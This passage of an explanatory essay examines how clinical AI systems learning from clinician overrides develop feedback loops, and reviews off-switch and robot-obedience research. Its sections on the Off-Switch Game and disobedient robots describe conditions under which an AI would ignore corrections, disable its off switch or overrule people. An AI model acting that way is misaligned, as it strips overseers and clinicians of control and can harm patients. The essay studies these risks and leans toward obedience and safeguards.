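One example is an organisation that has taught its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiology. When the clinicians override the system's referral recommendations, it makes fewer of them. Patients who needed a referral get worse, and nobody connects this to the missing recommendation. The usual indicators still look good because the reward model is consistent, overrides are rare and the competence estimates are stable.

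Experts can drop out of the data in the same way. If a few unlucky cases make the estimate of a clinician's competence too low, the deferral rule stops sending her cases, so she can't improve her record.

Deferral also strengthens amplification bias, the extra influence that competence weights give to mistakes shared by highly rated experts. If a third of the clinicians are highly rated and their responses count three times as much as other people's, they supply 60% of the weighted evidence when cases are spread evenly. If the system starts sending them 80% of the disputed cases, they supply 92%, leaving little influence for colleagues who could have contradicted them. Singh and colleagues add that highly rated clinicians may treat minority patients differently without a medical reason, and the system could learn to do the same.

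Habitual acceptance creates a different loop. Suppose 40% of clinicians are like Clinician C and accept 95% of all recommendations, while the rest read carefully and accept a certain bad recommendation only 30% of the time. Then 56% of the responses to that recommendation are acceptances, so the system records majority support for advice that most of the careful readers reject.

Low variation in responses doesn't reliably identify clinicians like Clinician C, because a careful clinician will also accept nearly everything if the software is very good. Singh and colleagues expect outcomes to separate the two eventually. They would consider the learning problem roughly solved for a field of medicine when clinicians with high and low competence estimates all override the software rarely and at about the same rate. Until outcomes separate the two kinds of clinician, this sign of success is unreliable,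 because it would also appear if everyone had started to behave like Clinician C.

### Experts who respond to their scores

People who know that a score affects them may change which cases they take. For example, two equally skilled surgeons might each start with the same mix of patients as Surgeon A earlier, with 80 whose predicted risk of death is 2% and 20 whose predicted risk is 10%. Among each surgeon's 20, five look much frailer than their records suggest and have an actual risk of 25%, while the other 15 have a 5% risk. One surgeon declines his five frail patients, and the other takes them on as well as his own five.

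| | Declines the frail patients | Takes them on |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 95 | 105 |
| Deaths predicted by the risk model | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Average number of deaths | 2.35 | 4.85 |
| Observed/expected | 0.76 | 1.18 |

A system that relied on these ratios would learn mostly from the surgeon who avoids frail patients. If the operation would have reduced those patients' risk of dying from 40% to 25%, refusing them also leads to more deaths whenever no one else operates on them.

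The best-known evidence comes from public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. In 2003, David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite compared Medicare patients there with those in other states. The report cards led providers to be more selective about which patients they treated, though they also improved the matching of patients to hospitals. Overall, spending on care rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

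Clinicians have less reason to game a competence weight that nobody sees than a published death rate. The supervisor's summary that Singh and colleagues propose falls somewhere in between. A clinician worried about her score can refer her hardest patients elsewhere if it depends on outcomes, or accept more of the software's recommendations if it depends on agreement with them. A hospital could reduce the temptation by using the estimates to offer help, not to decide pay or promotion.

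### When a system has reason to disregard a correction

A competence estimate can also determine whether a system accepts a correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims only to benefit the person, but it is unsure how much the action would help.

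Suppose it believes that the action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 7, because she stops the action exactly when it would do harm. If she decides correctly with probability p, waiting is worth:

10p − 3

This is more than 4 only if p is above 0.7. The robot should therefore wait if the person is more likely to be right than its own best guess, the same rule as in learning to defer.

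If an expert's accuracy is 90% but the robot estimates it at 65%, the robot will act immediately and get 4 instead of 6. Overconfidence has the same effect, because a robot that is 95% sure when it should be 70% sure will ignore anyone whose accuracy it estimates at below 95%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the benefit of waiting is:

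σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

Responsiveness measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. Waiting is worth more when the robot is less certain and the person's responsiveness is higher.

A developer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because that would make it less useful. In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. The game has only one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only new information. If the robot had another source of information, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

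Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the bell curve and the smooth model of human error as unrealistic in most cases, and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person communicates preferences, and the robot uses them to estimate the value of its actions. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. The argument for building uncertain systems still holds, but it still depends on a good estimate of the person.

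### Obedience with an incomplete model

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers a person's values from repeated orders, then does whatever seems best by those values, even if the latest order was different. They prove that with a correct model, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain from disobedience, but the longer it takes to learn the person's values.

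They then give the robot a wrong model. A robot that picks the values that best explain the orders makes the same choices even if its estimate of the person's consistency is wrong, just as a ranking of treatments stays the same when every beta is wrong by the same factor. The theoretically best robot, which also uses prior beliefs, can make different choices if that estimate is wrong. The result doesn't cover errors in the relative weights of several clinicians.

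Leaving out something the person cares about is a more serious error than including something irrelevant. In the simulations, robots with missing information obeyed too rarely and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Irrelevant information made robots more obedient, but they still did better than a robot that always obeys.

A system can underestimate a clinician who has information it lacks. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and a drug is right for 85 of them. After examining each patient, she correctly prescribes the drug to those 85 and withholds it from the other 15. A system that has only the records will rate the drug as right for all 100 and estimate her error rate at 15%. If it could overrule her, it would give the drug to the 15 patients who shouldn't have it.

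Milli and colleagues propose a way to check whether a robot's model is missing information. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and calculates how often it would have followed a first order if it had decided for itself. A robot with a complete model should nearly always follow a first order, because some set of values will usually make that order the best choice. If the robot often wouldn't have followed it, the model is probably incomplete and the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, ten orders were enough for this robot to do better than one without the check when information was missing, and equally well when none was.

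The check would be much less useful for overrides. It finds orders that no set of values could explain, but with only two treatments that differ in the record, some set of values can explain either choice, so the clinician above would never trigger it.

Milli and colleagues want robots to err on the side of obedience for now. A clinical system can follow that advice and still be selective about what it learns, because carrying out an override and training on it are separate steps. It can let Clinician B refer his patient without learning to recommend referral to every clinician. A low competence estimate is then a reason to offer help or a second opinion, but the clinician still decides what to do for the patient.

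### Safeguards and what they miss

Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally bringing back recommendations the system has come to disfavour, and checking the ones it no longer makes against guidelines. If the system brings them back at random, about 50 displays would almost certainly be enough to restore the good recommendation that clinicians accept 60% of the time. At a display rate of 2%, that takes two and a half months with 1,000 suitable patients a month but more than ten years with 20, so rare recommendations need a much higher rate. Doctors would also have to approve in advance which recommendations can be brought back, since some disfavoured ones are dangerous.

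Showing recommendations at random corrects errors caused by bad luck better than errors that most clinicians share. If most clinicians can't start the heart failure drug, they will refuse it again. Comparing outcomes between patients for whom the system showed the recommendation and patients for whom it didn't would avoid relying on the clinicians' judgement, but it takes a very large number of patients. In an earlier calculation, detecting the drug's effect took about 900 patients per group. If showing the recommendation raises the share of patients who get the drug by only 30 percentage points, the comparison needs about 10,000 per group.

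A random second review can find errors in cases that nobody disputes, including those the system decided with confidence and those a clinician accepted by reflex. Fifty reviews will include about five errors if 10% of these decisions are wrong, but there is a 60% chance that they will include none if 1% are wrong. The reviewers should decide before they see the original answer. The hospital should choose them from all qualified clinicians, because those with the highest estimates may share the habit that the review is meant to find. For the same reason, the hospital should sometimes send suitable cases to experts with low estimates, under supervision if necessary.

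The minimum beta in Singh and colleagues' formula keeps each expert's influence from falling below a set level. This lets a group of underrated experts affect the result, but raising the minimum also makes it easier for a mistaken majority to outweigh a correct minority. The minimum doesn't help when the system never shows a recommendation or never sends an expert a case, because there are no responses to weight. A hospital that can adopt only one of these safeguards would probably gain most from random review, provided that the review includes cases in which the system and the clinician agreed.
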